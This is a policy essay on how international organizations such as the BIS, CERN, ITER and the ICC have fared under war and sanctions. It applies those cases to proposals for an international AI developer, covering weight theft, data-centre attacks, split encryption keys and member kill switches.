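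The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes and genocide. The United States, which has never joined the court, has sanctioned ICC officials since February 2025 and sanctioned the whole court in October 2026.

### The Bank suspends Russia's central bank

Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and the European Union banned most dealings with Russia's central bank. Economists were unsure whether this would stop it from using its accounts at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), according to RegTech Africa. Their doubt was reasonable because, although Switzerland had adopted the EU's sanctions, the BIS's charter forbids the Swiss government to restrict what depositors keep there. If the BIS had relied on its immunity, Russia might have had the same safe route for its money that the Reichsbank had in 1939.

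On 10 March 2022 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) suspended the Russian central bank from all its services, meetings and other activities, but the Russian central bank kept its shares. A spokesperson said that the BIS was following sanctions "as applicable" and would not help anyone get around them, according to Euronews' *BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services* (2022). The National Bank of Ukraine had asked for the suspension, as it recorded in *Bank for International Settlements Suspends russian central bank's Access to BIS Services*.

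"As applicable" leaves open whether the sanctions bound the Bank or the Bank chose to follow them. The statement did not cite an article of the statutes or say who had made the decision. Following the sanctions was probably mostly a choice. Immunity stops governments from interfering with the Bank, but it doesn't oblige the Bank to serve every customer. The choice was also hard to avoid, because the Bank needs commercial banks and central banks to move dollars and euros, and the sanctions did bind those banks.

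During the Second World War, the Bank declared itself neutral and continued to deal with the Reichsbank. In 2022 it sided with the countries imposing sanctions, although most of them were not at war with Russia.

That choice later affected its other work. In October 2024 the Bank left mBridge, a digital payments project it had developed with the central banks of China, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and others. Some commentators had suggested that Russia and its partners could use the technology to avoid sanctions. The Bank's general manager denied that this was why the Bank was leaving, but stressed that it did not work with countries under sanctions.

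### How CERN let its agreement with Russia expire

Russia had been an observer at CERN since 1991 and took part in experiments under a cooperation agreement that entered into force in December 2019, according to CERN's *Russian Federation*. Because Russia was never a member, CERN did not have to expel it. CERN's Council, where the member states' governments sit, suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022.

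The Council went further in June 2022. According to Meduza (2024), CERN stopped issuing passes to people from Russian and Belarusian institutions, but those who already had one could keep working until the cooperation agreement expired on 30 November 2024. Such agreements last five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice, which the Council decided to do in December 2023 (CERN, 2023). The Council also terminated the separate agreements that let Russian institutes take part in individual experiments.

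CERN relied on an expiry date, as Switzerland had when it closed the League's radio station, so it did not have to prove that the other side had broken a promise. Waiting also gave people time to finish a doctorate or find another employer. A change of employer mattered because the Council's resolution, quoted in World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*, applied to institutes rather than nationality. A Russian physicist employed by a German university could stay. By the end, fewer than 350 scientists still belonged to a Russian institute, and most of them did not live in Geneva, according to The Swiss Times' *Cern ends cooperation with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024).

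CERN made one large exception, for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow. CERN Courier reported that the Council had suspended the institute's observer status and barred CERN scientists from the institute's committees. But the Council let CERN's cooperation agreement with the institute continue when it came up for renewal in January 2025. The legal distinction is that the institute is an international organization with several member states. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) describes the exception as a source of both hope and controversy. The critics have a point, since the institute is in Russia and Russia is by far its most important member.

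### Why ITER kept Russia

ITER is trying to show that nuclear fusion can produce more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. Its seven members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Their 2006 agreement lets any member except the EU, the host, withdraw after ten years, but has no procedure for expelling one. The EU could not have removed Russia without persuading the others to change the treaty, and China and India were unlikely to agree.

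The members also depend on each other's factories, because they pay for most of the project by building parts that have to fit together. In early 2023, a year into the war, a Russian-made ring magnet nine metres across arrived at the site from St Petersburg. Finding another manufacturer would have delayed a project that was already years late. Russia needed ITER too, because it had paid for expensive components that were of little use elsewhere.

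| | The Bank | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's position in 2021 | Its central bank was a shareholder | Observer with a cooperation agreement | Full member |
| Legal step | Suspension, citing sanctions | Suspension, then notice to end the agreement | None |
| What stopped | Services, meetings, other activities | Cooperation with Russian institutes | Nothing formally |
| What continued | Shareholding | Work with Russians employed elsewhere; agreement with Dubna | Membership and deliveries |

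What Russia could lose, and how easily, depended mainly on its legal position and on whether the others needed what it supplied. How strongly governments felt about the war explains little of the variation, since many of the same European countries had a say in all three.

### Should an organization exclude a country at war?

The case for excluding a state is strongest when its participation would help the war effort. An account at the Bank could have helped Russia pay for imports while its reserves elsewhere were frozen, and exclusion prevented this.

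CERN's case is weaker. It publishes its results, and cutting off a few hundred physicists was unlikely to affect the fighting. Supporters of the cutoff can reply that Ukraine is an associate member of CERN, and that it was unreasonable to ask Ukrainians to share committees with state institutes of the country invading them. Some of those institutes also do military work. These are decent reasons to suspend official ties, but they also apply to Dubna.

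On the other side, CERN had kept up contacts with Soviet scientists since 1964, through much of the Cold War, and such contacts are hard to rebuild. Excluding one invader also leads people to ask why an organization did not exclude others. CERN took no comparable step when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003. A government that expects a future majority to vote against it will notice this, and may keep its money, equipment or best people at home.

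Exclusion is therefore easier to defend when the rules state the grounds in advance and limit it to activities that could help the war effort. The Bank's suspension had a clear purpose but was not based on a published rule. CERN followed its agreements carefully but ended far more cooperation than the war required.

### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

President Donald Trump first sanctioned ICC officials in 2020, and President Joe Biden lifted those measures the following year. Trump issued a new order on 6 February 2025, *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court* (The White House, 2025), which initially named only the prosecutor, Karim Khan. The State Department added four judges in June, two more judges and both deputy prosecutors in August, and another two judges in December.

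On 18 August 2026 the United States sanctioned the ICC's Japanese president, Judge Tomoko Akane, and a Senegalese senior trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye. The court called the sanctions a "flagrant attack" on its independence, according to AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026).

In December 2025 the ICC itself was still not on the US sanctions list. Opinio Juris' *US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2025) attributed this to American reluctance to recognize the court's legal existence, and predicted that sanctioning it would probably require a new order. But on 9 October 2026 the State Department listed the court under the existing order, which it had by then used against 17 persons, including three Palestinian human rights groups, according to *October 9, 2026* (2026) on the specialist blog Mr. Sanctions.

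The listing blocks all ICC property in the United States or in the hands of Americans. *'Piece by piece'* (Quell, 2026) reports that it also cuts the court off from American banks and technology companies and from using dollars, but that American businesses have six months to end their dealings with it. Most of the effect should therefore come on 7 April 2027. The US Treasury also issued four general licences, which are standing permissions that require no application. Judging by their titles, which Mr. Sanctions lists, they cover certain transactions with the court, telecommunications and business software, pension payments, and some of the ICC's detainees.

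### Why immunity gives so little protection

A 2002 agreement among the ICC's member states protects the court's property from seizure and any other interference, wherever the property is and whoever holds it. But the United States is not a party to the agreement, so US sanctions do not breach it. The agreement also binds states, not companies, so it does not stop a bank in The Hague from dropping the court as a customer, even though the Netherlands must keep its police out of the court's building.

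Suppose the ICC wants to pay an investigator in Uganda $5,000. Its Dutch bank would normally send the payment through a correspondent bank in New York, where banks settle most dollar payments. The New York bank would have to block the money and report it to the Treasury, so a cautious Dutch bank will refuse to send it. The Dutch bank may also refuse payments in euros, because the American order allows sanctions on foreigners who assist the ICC, and losing access to dollars would cost the bank far more than losing one customer.

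US sanctions have already led private companies to cut off services to ICC judges and prosecutors. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and that British banks had blocked his accounts. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the ICC. Both statements could be true, since the first concerns one official and the second the whole institution. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told *Le Monde* that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France.

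American sanctions have an unusual reach compared with Russia's pressure on the same court. In December 2025 a Moscow court sentenced Khan and eight ICC judges to prison in their absence. They have to avoid Russia and its allies, but the sentences did not affect their bank cards in The Hague. American sanctions also reach further today than in 1941, when the Bank lost the use of its assets in New York but could still keep its books in Basel without an American supplier. A modern court keeps its evidence, witness files and email in software that often comes from American companies.

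### The dispute over jurisdiction

The US government objects that the ICC claims power over citizens of countries that never accepted its authority. In August 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio justified the sanctions on Akane and Seye by saying they had pursued officials whose governments had not consented (Massoud, 2026, *US sanctions imposed on ICC president and senior lawyer*). The main US grievances are the 2024 arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, over alleged crimes in Gaza, which Israel denies, and an investigation in Afghanistan that might have included American troops. ICC judges have since closed the part of that investigation concerning American troops, but the sanctions remain.

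The Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, gives the court jurisdiction over crimes committed by its members' citizens anywhere and by anyone on its members' territory. This is hard to object to when the accused is an ordinary soldier or official. France can try an American for a murder in Paris without US consent, and because France is a member, the ICC can try an American for war crimes committed there in much the same way.

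The American argument is stronger for sitting heads of state and government. National courts normally cannot try another country's serving leader, so it is less obvious that a group of states can give an international court a power none of them has alone. ICC judges have held that this immunity does not apply before an international court, but lawyers still disagree. Van den Berg (2026) reports in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* that several diplomats from member states said privately that the rule for leaders of non-member states could be clarified.

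Even a good legal objection does not explain the scale of the sanctions on the ICC. Rubio described their purpose as "crippling its ability to operate against us", and they affect every case, including those in which the United States has no interest. The ICC responded by calling them an attempt to obstruct justice and an attack on the principle that nobody is above the law.

The ICC cannot count on rivalry among the great powers to protect it, as the Bank could in the Second World War, when both sides hoped to use the Bank afterwards. In November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, who is wanted by the ICC for alleged war crimes in Ukraine, all called for the court to lose jurisdiction over sitting heads of state.

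### How the court and its members have responded

American courts have helped Americans most. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine ruled that the sanctions order probably violated the free speech rights of two American human rights advocates who had worked with the ICC, and barred the government from enforcing it against them. Three ICC judges are now suing to overturn the order and the sanctions on them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. Their case is harder because the US Supreme Court has held that foreigners abroad generally cannot rely on the Constitution. They may do better by arguing that the president exceeded the powers Congress gave him. Balouziyeh (2026), in *[R]evolution or Devolution for International Criminal Justice?* reported that a ruling on the sanctions was still pending in early November 2026.

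The court has also tried to depend less on American services. In September 2025, expecting sanctions on the whole institution, it paid its staff their salaries for the rest of the year in advance. The following month, German newspapers reported that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. Unlike the advance salaries, the new software should still help the court after any one set of sanctions ends.

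The EU has been slow to use a stronger tool, its blocking statute. The statute forbids European companies to obey foreign sanctions that the European Commission has listed, and lets them sue for losses those sanctions cause. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called it the "nuclear option". On 3 November, *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) urged the Commission to activate it before the American licence expires.

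The EU's blocking statute may not work very well. The Atlantic Council points out that ING, Rabobank and ABN AMRO, the largest Dutch banks, do business in the United States and would have to break either American or European law. TRT World Research Centre's *A Shield with Gaps*, which examines a proposal by Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, to use the statute, doubts that the EU can make companies put its law above access to the American market. When the EU extended the statute to American sanctions on Iran in 2018, most large European companies left Iran anyway.

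But the ICC needs much less than Iran did. With a budget of roughly €200 million a year, it could manage with one willing bank and a few technology suppliers, preferably ones with no American business. European governments could promise to cover such a bank's losses, which they could hardly have done for all trade with Iran. The bank would still risk being sanctioned by the United States.

The ICC's members have so far preferred to negotiate. On 7 December 2026, all 125 approved a contact group of up to 11 states, including the Netherlands, to seek an end to the sanctions, according to The Express Tribune's *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026). They did not adopt American demands to limit investigations of political and military leaders, and the group cannot make decisions for all the members. Kyra Wigard, a law professor at Utrecht, said that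 the resolution does not let the group trade away an investigation or rewrite the statute. That limit protects the judges' independence but leaves the negotiators with little to offer Washington. The group must report to the ICC every month, or about four times before the American deadline in April.

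## What would governments want from an international AI developer in a war?

Governments at war would want to use the models of an international organization that developed advanced AI, and to keep their enemies from using them. By contrast, the United States wants the International Criminal Court to drop certain cases but does not want to run the court. The published proposals for an international AI developer cover guards, locks and limits on computing in some detail, but contain very little about immunity or war.

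### What the proposals describe

The most ambitious proposal is for a Multinational AGI Consortium. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a treaty that would make the consortium the only institution in the world allowed to develop AI beyond a set limit, which it suggests should be 10²⁴ calculations in training. Member states would make cloud companies block any larger training run and would ban exports of AI chips to non-member countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at twenty times that limit, so the monopoly would cover practically every leading model.

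MAGIC would work in a single facility and keep its sensitive systems off the internet. Its scientists would work in separate groups, accept monitoring of their private lives and sign secrecy agreements backed by prison sentences. The proposal calls for a site in a neutral country and suggests Singapore because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

The proposal does not mention immunities or a headquarters agreement, or say what would happen if two members went to war. Immunity would complicate the proposal's security plan. An international organization has no prisons, so Singapore or an employee's home country would have to prosecute a leak. If staff had the usual immunity for official acts, the organization might first have to waive it.

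A "CERN for AI" is a looser idea. Chatham House, a British policy institute, describes a body that would research AI safety and probably would not control the most capable models. Chatham House does mention immunities, arguing that CERN's legal status and direct government funding protect it from political pressure. That is only partly right, because immunity keeps the host's police and courts out of CERN but did not stop member governments from using CERN's Council to cut off Russian institutes.

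*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European institution that would build cutting-edge models as well as study them. The institution would cost €30–35 billion over three years, about €25 billion of it for data centres. Its first members would be EU states, neighbouring states, and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The paper lists seven legal requirements, including flexible hiring and private funding, but not immunity. It rejects a treaty organization as too slow to set up and prefers a Joint Undertaking, a legal form under EU law. The EU's supercomputing programme took that form and was running ten months after it was proposed. That speed is an advantage in AI, but EU law does not bind the United States or China.

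### How its assets compare with gold

| What the body would hold | How a government could take or stop it | How it differs from the Bank's gold |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copy them | The owner keeps the original and may notice nothing |
| Chips | Seize them or block replacements | They lose most of their value within years |
| Power supply | Cut it off outside the building | Gold in a vault needs none |
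| Expert staff | Call them home, prosecute them or hire them | They have passports and families |
| Research secrets | Question someone who knows them | One conversation may be enough |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. In a 1948 settlement, the Bank for International Settlements gave up 3,740 kg of gold. A similar settlement would not work for stolen weights, because a government could return them and keep a copy. Copying would also let an AI body keep a backup in another country, but each backup would give thieves another copy to steal.

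Chips create the opposite problem. The United States froze the Bank's American assets in 1941 and released them seven years later, when they were still usable. Petropoulos and colleagues put the average lifespan of an AI chip at four years, so a seven-year freeze would do almost as much damage as confiscation, even if the body kept ownership of its chips.

The treaty could exempt staff from military service, as the UN's 1946 Convention does, and protect them from prosecution for official acts. Their home governments could still call them back, cancel their passports or threaten their relatives. Some staff would also want to help their own country, as Joseph Avenol did when he offered the French government his resignation as head of the League of Nations.

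Even if the body did only safety research, its secrets would still be valuable. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that releasing a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller system could make the largest existing systems much more powerful. They propose vetting such research before sharing it, even with researchers from member states.

Gold helped a belligerent pay for imports, but an AI model could help it fight, for example by finding ways into enemy networks. Governments would want MAGIC's model even more because, under its monopoly, no member would be allowed an equivalent model of its own.

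### Requisition by the host

Most governments can take control of private resources in an emergency. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the US president might do this with AI. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of the materials, services and facilities needed to fulfil them. The government could perhaps use the Act to monopolize computing without formally nationalizing any company, but experts disagree about whether it could do so without approval from Congress or the courts.

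A treaty clause against requisition would stop a host state from using such a law on the AI body's own chips. But the host could still order a power company to supply arms factories first, or a repair firm to give priority to the army, because those companies have no immunity. The body could not easily replace the lost power. Belfield estimates that a leading training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce.

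A host might do this without hostility toward the organization. If electricity ran short in a war, few governments would black out a city to keep a training run going. A security clause in the headquarters agreement would give the host another argument for taking control, especially if it feared that enemy nationals were working there.

### Controls on chips and remote computing

The country that supplies the chips may have more power over an AI body than the host country does. Belfield notes that for many of the steps in making advanced AI chips, only one to three companies can do the work. Each type of nuclear equipment covered by a similar export regime has between six and 59 manufacturers. An organization that lost access to one chip supplier might not find another.

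Governments can also try to control who uses a chip after it leaves the country. Belfield suggests that auditors could receive regular usage reports from the largest data centres and check built-in features of the chips, such as location tracking. Only countries that complied with international safeguards could import the most advanced chips.

Controls like these could be awkward for a laboratory in Singapore that wanted to let Chinese and American researchers use the same machines. If the United States objected to Chinese access, the laboratory could still depend on a licence from Washington despite being in a neutral country.

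The body's treaty could partly help. Section 7 of the UN's 1946 Convention exempts goods the UN imports or exports for official use from trade restrictions. A similar clause would let the AI body argue that a member could not refuse it an export licence. But the clause would not require companies to sell to the body, and it would not bind countries outside the treaty. MAGIC would also depend on export controls to enforce its monopoly, so its members would have to maintain controls that one of them might later use against it.

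### Copying without entering

A government that copied an AI body's weights over a network would violate its archives without entering its premises. The body could complain only after it had discovered the theft and proved which government was responsible.

Such attacks are hard to prevent. RAND, an American research institute, defines five levels of security for AI developers. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third level, which should probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Keeping out a state would take the fourth or fifth.

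An AI body with a large security budget might protect itself better than companies did in 2024. But guards at the entrance and a treaty clause keeping the police out would not protect it from an attack over a network.

MAGIC's plan to keep sensitive systems off the internet is sensible, because a thief would then probably need help from someone inside. It would suit the European proposal less well, since Petropoulos and colleagues want to work with outside researchers and license models to companies. A company that runs a licensed model on its own machines needs the weights, so the body would also depend on its customers' security.

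Companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights without a government's help, according to a RAND report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse. For an American company, the obvious partner is an American intelligence agency. An international body would have to choose which country's agency to work with, and that agency would learn the body's weaknesses. Other members would have good reason to object.

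### Which data centres have been hit?

Physical attacks on data centres became much more common in 2026. CEOBS, which studies the environmental effects of war, cites a conservative estimate of 27 by 17 October. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) called such attacks "unique to 2026", but Microsoft reported that Ukrainian government data centres were among Russia's first cruise missile targets in 2022, according to CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026). The table lists some of the best documented attacks.

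| Date in 2026 | Site | Attacker | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Amazon, United Arab Emirates | Iran | Data held only in one of three zones could not be restored |
| March or April, and 21 July | Amazon, Bahrain | Iran | Still offline in September |
| 25 September | Solomianskyi district, Kyiv | Russia | Disrupted internet access for 100,000 households |
| 7–8 October | Yandex, Sasovo | Ukraine | Fire and complete shutdown |
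| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga | Ukraine | Damage to part of the site |
| About 11 October | Yandex, Vladimir | Ukraine | Complete shutdown |

*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) dates the first strikes on Amazon to March, while CNN dates the Bahrain strike to 30 April. The United States also struck an Iranian data centre, apparently the bank facility in Tehran mentioned in 凤凰网's *美伊战事新变化* (2026). The details of the Kyiv attack come from TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026).

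The strike on Sasovo is the closest to an attack on an AI developer. Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, reportedly housed two of its three supercomputers for training AI models at the site (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) treated the strikes as an attack on both Russian AI and online services.

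A developer can do little to protect a building from missiles. An insurance executive told CNN that data centres are essentially warehouses full of expensive equipment and are difficult to harden against bombs and drones. Companies rely on spare capacity elsewhere, and Amazon's losses in the Emirates show the risk of keeping data in only one zone. MAGIC's single site would be easier to guard but would have no spare capacity elsewhere. The proposal also allows for a network of fewer than ten laboratories, with some loss of security and control.

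The Gulf attacks also show that an enemy can stop seeing a country as neutral because of the technology it chooses. According to CNN, six Gulf states promised the United States AI investments worth over $2 trillion and had to give up comparable Chinese technology as part of the deal. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for treating these investments as a test of loyalty and then using the data centres for military work. Singapore would have to avoid both problems, which would be hard if its laboratory could buy the best chips only from American companies.

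### When is a data centre a lawful target?

Data centres fall under the same rule as UN schools and clinics. Civilian infrastructure becomes a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage (Schmitt 2026, *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*). The attacks of 2026 have made the rule harder to apply. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt 2026) examines four major legal questions about the Russian and Ukrainian strikes alone.

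Whether an AI body's data centre could lawfully be attacked would depend mostly on who used its computers. A data centre training a general model that no army used would remain civilian. If one side's army used a model running there to choose targets, the other side could lawfully attack the data centre within the usual limits. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest letting outside companies use spare capacity, but a single customer with a military contract could make the data centre a target.

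A building's intended use also matters under the law, so an attacker could claim that the enemy meant to use a model still in training. MAGIC's secrecy would make this claim hard to disprove. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, said of data centres in general that they "don't carry a sticker" to show which ones hold military data.

Both Iran and Russia have used this kind of argument. Iran said it struck Amazon's site in Bahrain because the company provided cloud services for American military intelligence. Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, but that alone does not prove the Bahrain site was doing military work. Russia said Ukrainian military intelligence used the site it hit in Kyiv (Morales, 2026, *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*).

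Iran's latest threat has a much weaker legal basis. On 30 November, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reported a warning from Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, that Iran could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" by attacking American-linked data centres if the United States resumed its strikes. Economic damage is not by itself the military advantage that Schmitt's test requires. An AI body that did no military work could still be an attractive target for a government that wanted to hurt the economies of the body's members.

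Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) argue in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine how much danger civilians face in a war. An AI body therefore has reason, before any war, to build its data centres away from cities and military bases and not to share buildings with commercial customers.

### Would a shared developer be safer?

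Supporters of a joint project can reply that most of these dangers are worse for a national project. Belfield argues that a partnership between the United States and its allies would be more secure, peaceful and legitimate than a project run by one country or a large technology company, and would look less threatening to others.

The argument is stronger for a body that includes all the major powers. If Chinese, American and European scientists worked in the same building, a member government that bombed it would kill its own citizens, destroy equipment it had helped pay for, lose its share of future medical and scientific discoveries, and anger every other member. It would suffer none of these losses by destroying an enemy's national laboratory. Members would also have less reason to attack the shared laboratory, because their own scientists could tell them what it was building.

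A shared developer looks attractive compared with the "Threat of Sabotage" scenario in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), in which countries slow each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them and the risk of war is high. A shared developer could remove much of the motive for sabotage, since no country would need to fear that a rival was about to get ahead in secret. Shared interests have also protected international organizations in the past. Both sides in the Second World War wanted to keep the Bank for International Settlements, and ITER's members kept working with Russia partly because they needed its magnets.

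This protection works only if every state able to destroy the laboratory would lose something important by doing so. Belfield's proposed partnership would not meet this condition at first, because it leaves agreements with adversaries until its last stage. Until then, China would have no stake in the project and might well see it as a hostile alliance's weapons programme.

The threat of shared loss also protects an organization only if its members have no substitute for what would be destroyed. Russia could not have copied ITER's reactor, but a member of an AI body might secretly copy the body's best model. It could then destroy the original, losing little itself while depriving its rivals of the model. The threat of shared loss does not deter copying either, because copying destroys nothing. If members suspected each other of planning to steal the weights, each would have a reason to steal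 them first.

No belligerent should be able to capture the laboratory intact. If the host joined one side, the other side would have to choose between destroying the laboratory and leaving it to the enemy. Shared ownership would then offer little protection, just as membership of the Danube commissions was of little use to Britain and France once Soviet troops held the river.

Finally, members need to see that the laboratory is not working for their enemies, even during a war. Barnett and Scher think their sabotage scenario is stable only if countries can see each other's projects clearly, and they doubt that this will last. A joint laboratory could make its work easier to see by giving scientists from every member access to it. But the more these scientists could see, the easier it would be for one of them to steal the work.

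Shared ownership is therefore likely to protect an AI body best in a limited crisis, when its members still expect to work together afterwards. It would offer much less protection in a war between the United States and China. Both countries already have strong AI companies, so either could do without a modest "CERN for AI". Under MAGIC, they would have given up those alternatives, so each would lose more by destroying the laboratory but would also gain much more by seizing it.

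## Which arrangements could protect an AI developer when its immunity fails?

A treaty will not stop a government that has decided to seize a shared laboratory, but the laboratory's members can make seizure less rewarding, for example by encrypting the model with a key that no single state holds. Forethought, a research organization, has published a concrete plan of this kind.

### An AI project modelled on Intelsat

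Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses Intelsat as its model, which governments founded to establish and own a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argues that Intelsat proves governments can jointly build a technology with both commercial and strategic value. The AGI organization would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. The organization would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would need its approval for any training run above 10²⁷ calculations.

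The United States would get half the data centres and 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Both concessions are meant to persuade it to join, since it leads in AI and could go ahead without partners. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). Forethought reasons that giving other countries a say over only a few decisions makes the plan more feasible and less bureaucratic.

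The United States would host half the machines and might take full control of them once they had produced AGI. To guard against this, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. Strict security would address the risk that a country outside the project steals the weights and builds something more advanced with less care.

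The United States could veto any major decision, because all the other voters together have at most 48 percent of the vote, but six other founders could combine their parts of the key and decrypt the weights without US participation. The United States would probably object. Forethought already suspects that it would refuse the kill switches, and a footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* offers a milder variant in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. Under that variant, the United States could still seize a smaller working system.

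Forethought calls the plan work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The draft treaty does not mention immunity, war or withdrawal. It would also be temporary, since members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. They would therefore renegotiate just when the strongest member had the most to gain from leaving.

### Five members and one key

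Suppose five members, A to E, train a model together and encrypt the weights. They split the key into five parts, one for each member, and choose how many parts are needed to rebuild the key.

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to do this with school algebra. Say the key is the number 7 and the rule requires three parts. A computer picks a random curve that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x + 2x², and gives each member one point on it. For x = 1 to 5, A gets 12, B gets 21, C gets 34, D gets 51 and E gets 72. Only one curve of this type passes through any three of the points, so A, B and C can calculate the key as 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Many such curves pass through D's and E's points, so those two cannot tell which is right. Real keys are far longer, and Shamir's method uses remainders after division by a prime number so that two parts reveal nothing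 about the key. If the rule requires four parts, the computer adds an x³ term.

War then breaks out, with A, B and C on one side and D and E on the other.

| | Three parts needed | Four parts needed |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Can unlock the model | Need one part from D or E |
| D and E | Need one part from the other side, and cannot block it | Need two parts from the other side, but can block it |
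| Parts the group can afford to lose | Two | One |

Under the three-part rule, the larger alliance keeps the model and the smaller one loses it. D and E can foresee this, so they have a reason to copy the weights or sabotage the laboratory before the war starts. The four-part rule removes that reason but leaves everyone without the model, including any hospitals or power companies that rely on it.

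The four-part rule is also vulnerable because A, B and C need only one more part. If their armies occupy D, they can force its officials to hand one over, much as German soldiers reportedly obtained the transfer orders in Prague in 1939. Shamir's method offers a partial defence, because members can make a captured part useless by issuing new parts for the same key and destroying the old ones. But they would have to do this in time, and four of them would first have to rebuild the key.

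Members can also lose their parts by accident. In 2025 an association of cryptologists divided the key to its online election among three trustees and required all three parts to decrypt the result. One trustee lost his part, and the association had to nullify the election (Schneier, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). It then switched to requiring two of the three parts (Slashdot, *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key*, 2025). *Secret Sharing*, a textbook chapter, describes a root key of the internet that any five of seven holders can rebuild after a disaster.

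Even with the key, the winning side needs a copy of the encrypted file and enough chips to run the model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, recommends linking at least 64 chips to run its Kimi K3 model. If D hosts the only large data centre, A, B and C could unlock the model but not run it.

The biggest weakness is that a key protects only a stored model. A data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the machines while it runs may be able to copy them without anyone's permission. If A is hosting the running model when war breaks out, the number of parts may hardly matter. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that would encrypt weights during training, so that only authorized chips could decrypt and run the model. This would make copying harder, but according to the paper it does not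 prevent misuse by insiders after training.

### An off switch for every member

If each member has a switch that shuts the model down, A, B and C can still unlock it under the three-part rule, but D alone can turn it off again. In practice, the model runs only while all five members allow it.

That is true only if the switch works, and A could cut the connection to its data centre before D sent the signal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) mentions an alternative in which chips need continuing approval from several countries to keep running. Cutting the connection would then stop the chips. But a damaged cable could stop them too, even if every government wanted the model to run.

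A shutdown also cannot disable a copy that someone has moved to ordinary chips, so the switches work best before a crisis, while the weights are still where members expect them.

Some researchers think no single state should have this power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that remote controls on chips should require authorization from several parties. It cites a warning by the researcher Heim that even allies might avoid chips with a remote off switch for fear of depending on whoever controlled it. For an AI body, requiring two members to agree would guard against one government's bad judgement, or a thief with one government's password. But D and E could still act together in the five-member war, and a member fighting alone could not stop the other four from doing so.

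### Where to put the laboratory and how it should behave

Divided keys are new to international organizations, but there is historical evidence on older precautions. A neutral host works best when every belligerent wants the organization to survive, as the Bank's wartime years in Switzerland showed. The main weakness of this arrangement is the host's caution. Switzerland closed the League's radio station in the name of neutrality, and a nervous host might likewise order an AI laboratory to disconnect from the outside world. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also put important AI infrastructure in third countries, where it could be confiscated or destroyed if one of them withdrew. That might discourage withdrawal, but it would expose the host to pressure from both sides.

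Dispersed facilities protect against attacks like those on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, because the sites that aren't hit can keep working. They also make seizure harder, just as keeping the League's money in several countries made it harder for Avenol to seize.

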